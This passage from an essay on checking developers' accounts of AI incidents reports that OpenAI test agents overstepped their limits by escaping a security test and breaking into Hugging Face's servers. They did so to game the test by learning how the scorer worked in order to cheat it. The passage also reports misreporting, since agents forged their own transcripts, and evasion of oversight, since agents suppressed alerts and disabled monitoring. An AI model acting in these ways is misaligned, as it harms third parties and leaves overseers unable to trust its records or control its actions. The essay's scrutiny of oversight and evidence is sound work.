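| The developer told the government within 30 days of discovering the breach | Only in part: the government can confirm when it was told, but the date of discovery is in the developer's records |
| The agent opened no personal health records | Only if voters can see complete access logs and understand them |
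| The agent was only searching for answers to a test | No |

Even simple claims need more than one source. In April 2026 a Polymarket bet on the temperature in Paris depended on a single airport sensor, whose readings contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won over $21,000, and Gensyn reports that the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. A developer's status page would be just as poor a basis for settling a bet on whether its service had failed.

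A larger reward would not help voters judge the last claim in the table. It might lead them to read every public document about the incident, but it would not give them the agent's logs or the expertise to interpret its behaviour. They would still have to guess how the others would vote, and the easiest guess might be the explanation everyone had already read, which is usually the developer's.

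## Who establishes what happened in an AI incident, and who controls the evidence?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. Nobody disputes that now, but outsiders who want to know how many agents took part, or why they did it, depend on records that OpenAI holds and can refuse to share.

### What each company could see

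OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents left their test environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. Its logs showed which accounts and servers the intruder had used, and its forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the logs. But the logs couldn't show what instructions the agents had received, what reasoning they had written down or what they had told one another.

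OpenAI had all of that but didn't yet know it mattered. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate some agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they told Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also found the network name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned through this exchange that it was responsible.

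That match is the best-supported fact about the incident. The two companies collected their evidence separately, and both sets contained the same credentials, server name and outside storage account. OpenAI also had strong reason to want the match to be false.

Outsiders will find it harder to check what OpenAI knew before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's own report, which describes a network alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the same kind of test and advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. These admissions are believable because they embarrass the company, but an outsider cannot tell whether the account is complete.

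OpenAI also corrected its first public statement, for example by adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes aren't a failure if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they did and didn't receive.

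The original plan was two days on the premises at the end of July. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how an attack unfolded but not what share of the agents joined the attack, because agents that stayed out are less likely to be in the sample.

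The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back. On their third visit, in mid-August, it gave them 1,196 transcripts. These were chosen by a simpler rule, which covered any agent in the test that had used the main message board, where agents left notes for one another without permission. Some were also in the earlier set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also supplied the board's contents, more than 70,000 messages and files. The extra time let the investigators correct mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

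OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. They left out:

- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had compromised anyone's security;
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned suitable repairs.

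The choice of dates to study matters too. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traces the behaviour to May, before the period it asked the outsiders to study. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would want a full investigation to look for the training runs that encouraged the misbehaviour and assess whether the planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

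### The two reports compared

Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's had 37 pages and the outside one 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and his co-authors had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check it, but OpenAI had drawn on their findings to write it. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not the kind of independent agreement that Goldman thinks a novice can rely on.

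| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | How far METR and Redwood could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents? | Gives no total in its account of the intrusion | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Counted from data that OpenAI supplied, with a test for gaps |
| Did they coordinate? | Yes, by sharing tools, files and credentials | Yes, in large projects where some agents gave others assignments | Read in the messages and transcripts, mostly by AI |
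| What was the motive? | To solve the test's tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in order to cheat it | Inferred from the agents' written reasoning |
| Which models? | Mostly an unreleased research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% and 5% of the agents | Supported by the transcripts, but took OpenAI's word that it never meant to release the research model |
| What was the damage? | Commands run on 41 servers, four repositories downloaded | Outside the agreed questions | Not checked |

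To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although some transcripts were incomplete. This is a good way to find a missing transcript when the agent's messages are still on the board, but it would not reveal an agent whose messages were missing too. OpenAI assured the investigators that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had.

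The reports agree on coordination, and the outside report goes further. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. It is less clear why the agents cooperated so readily. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain it, but that question was outside the agreed scope.

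It is easy to miss that OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI's report explains that the agents expected Hugging Face to have solutions and other material that would help with their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already had a way to produce the right answers. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they found it within four hours, days before the attack. But the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they went looking for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Agents that already have the answers have little reason to steal them, so the outside explanation is more convincing.

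Both explanations fit the phrase "trying to solve the evaluation", but a committee that heard only that phrase would picture a student looking up an answer rather than one studying how to deceive the examiner. Hugging Face could not see either explanation in its own logs. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent wasn't trying to break things and seemed to be mapping out what it could do. That describes the agent's behavior inside Hugging Face's systems, where nobody could read its reasoning.

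### Records that agents altered and AI read

One weakness in the evidence, which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge, is that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts. In one transcript the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear cases of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious trials, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

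A daily hash of the logs would not have helped here, because the logs contained false entries from the start. The danger may be growing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Logs on a victim's machines are a useful comparison, provided the agents could not change those too.

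The other weakness was the amount of text. Three people had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. In one case it missed a lot of data, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once it summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear.

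GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand, and they are probably right that nobody could have covered the material in six days without AI. Their count of agents deserves more confidence than their account of the agents' reasons, because the count rests on messages that a program can match and recount.

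### When nobody outside knows

Hugging Face detected the intruder in its systems within days and disclosed the intrusion publicly, so OpenAI could compare that account with its own records. In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the June breach from OpenAI 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI had discovered the breach in August, 10 to 40 days before it told the government.

Challenging OpenAI's claims could not have shortened those 12 weeks, because OpenAI made no claim about Medicare until September. The people affected also couldn't draw conclusions from its silence, as a suspicious judge might, because they didn't know it had anything to disclose.

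One way around this would be to require companies to make regular statements, such as "in June our agents entered no outside system without permission". A company that had not searched its logs would then have to search them, admit that it hadn't, or risk making a false claim. OpenAI would have had to correct its statement for June in September, and the correction would have shown how long its search had taken.

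Since the summer, OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and telling the organisations concerned. It had notified more than 100 by the start of October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), and it stresses that a notice doesn't always mean an agent saw confidential information. Each organisation can check the notice against its own logs, if it still has them. Many organisations delete old logs to save space, so a notice that arrives months later may come too late to check.

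### The terms for evaluators inside the companies

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI would follow Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control.

In the negotiations that followed, however, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The parties also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic disputed this description of its talks, and by 8 October its position seemed to have softened. OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not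 to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
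|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice (four months) | OpenAI picks the staff it may speak to, and may withhold information for reasons of security, trade secrecy or technical difficulty |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour (six weeks) | It sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
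| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

This is more access than outsiders have usually had. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and discussions with engineers where an evaluation needs them. Employees still have much more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees.

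OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Evaluators may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the arrangements don't keep Altman's promise.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes with evaluators and for disclosure periods around publication. The company's September principles, described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), also give a developer time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about why an incident happened, since the public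 may meanwhile be deciding whether to trust the company's own explanation.

### What evaluators risk by being blunt

A developer can influence what evaluators publish even without a veto, because it decides whether to invite them back. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

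They also say that OpenAI's comments led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and that they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing these influences, but readers can't see what they would have written if they were never going to need OpenAI's help again.

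Investigators may also depend on the developer for free and fast use of its models. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses in this way, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. An evaluator with a budget of $500,000 would have had to spend four-fifths of it on those models. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use them from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Each visit allowed only two days on the premises, so the limit largely determined how much they could read. A developer could therefore keep an investigation shallow by not raising the limit, without refusing access to anything.

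Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, including control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But the letter can't fund evaluators, and an evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't.

### Three dismissals

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data it gave them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

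Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The three added in their joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, as Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

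OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a more serious breach of trust than the letter suggested. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and promised to go ahead with outside assessments. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

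The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The dismissed researchers have an interest in being believed, and a company may have good reasons for keeping a personnel file confidential. But only OpenAI has seen both the file and the rules it applied, so the researchers can't answer specific charges and nobody else can check them.

Whatever the reason, other employees now have to guess which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired. The new terms may make them more cautious, because according to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI must be involved before Apollo's staff have any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list. An employee who wanted to report something awkward therefore couldn't do so without OpenAI knowing first. A written list of subjects that staff may discuss freely would protect honest employees and real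 secrets better than a list of approved people.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Even a well-documented finding may change nothing if nobody has to respond to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, published in November) examines 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluators issued between March 2023 and August 2026. It counts 1,120 findings and classes 211 of them as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Of those 211, 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

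They found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). For the other 25, the company credited the evaluation for a response such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that fixes a fault quietly, or without mentioning who found it, is counted here as not responding. The figure also depends on the authors' judgment of which findings were serious and what response would have been proportionate. Still, an insurer or a legislator can't rely on a repair that no company will confirm, and requiring developers to answer each serious finding in public would put little burden on them.

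### Laws on audits and incident reports

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed in September, includes independent evaluation among its four measures. The one-page accord does not explain how the evaluations should work, as Reuters notes. State laws can be more specific. For someone who can't check a developer's claims, what matters most is who picks the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone can contest the result.

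Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits a company's routine procedures better than a sudden incident, because logs and witnesses may be gone by the time the auditor arrives. It could still help after an incident if the auditor checked that the company keeps complete logs and searches them. The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that auditors will report less truthfully if developers pick and pay them.

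As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, giving the state some say over who could be an inspector. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. But that defence would have worked against victims, who have the strongest reason to challenge a developer's claims.

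AB 1405, also in its 2025 version, required AI auditors to register with California and allowed the public to report an auditor's misconduct. This would help against a corrupt auditor, but a misconduct report is not a way to reopen an honest auditor's mistaken finding.

Incident-reporting laws address the problem in the Medicare case, where no one outside knew there was anything to ask about. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. For a breach like the Medicare one, they would have begun in August, not June, so a developer that searches its logs slowly gets more time.

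The law also defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent reading unpublished health statistics would probably not qualify. Members of the public can report incidents to the state too, but only those they know about.

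### Who loses money over a false report

Developers don't have to deposit a stake when they publish an account of an incident. A developer that publishes a false account risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for certain false statements about catastrophic risk. By the earlier formula for stakes, a $1 million penalty deters a lie that would gain the developer $10 million only if the chance of being caught is above 91%. Few outsiders could detect lies that reliably using logs that belong to the developer.

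On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming that it had endangered the public and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He calls the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and points to its published reports.

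*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, half the value of the free credits that METR and Redwood used in six days. A court could count many more violations, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, which could be far larger. For anyone trying to establish what happened, the lawsuit may be most useful as a source of evidence, since a court can order OpenAI to produce records that it would not give an evaluator.

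| | Incident report today | Incident report with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge it | Anyone in public, but in court only the state or someone with a legal claim | Anyone who deposits a bond in time |
| What evidence the challenger sees | What the developer offers or a court orders | What the terms require |
| What the developer loses if it is false | Reputation, and perhaps money after a lawsuit | The stake |
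| What a successful challenger gets | Usually nothing, unless a court awards damages | Part of the stake |
| Who pays for a check that finds nothing wrong | Whoever did the checking | Whoever did the checking |

Today, most of the losses fall on people who made no claim. Hugging Face had to repair its systems, and evaluators may lose access if they annoy a developer. Requiring developers to put up a stake on their claims would shift more of the risk to them, but it would also require a judge or jury who could understand the evidence and a challenger who could obtain it.

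The challenge window would have to allow for this. Suppose OpenAI had staked money on its account of the breach, and a 14-day window had opened on 29 July, when the outside investigators first arrived. It would have closed on 12 August, three days before they returned to examine the fuller set of transcripts. A developer could win a dispute by being slow to hand over its records, unless the window was paused whenever a challenger was waiting for them.
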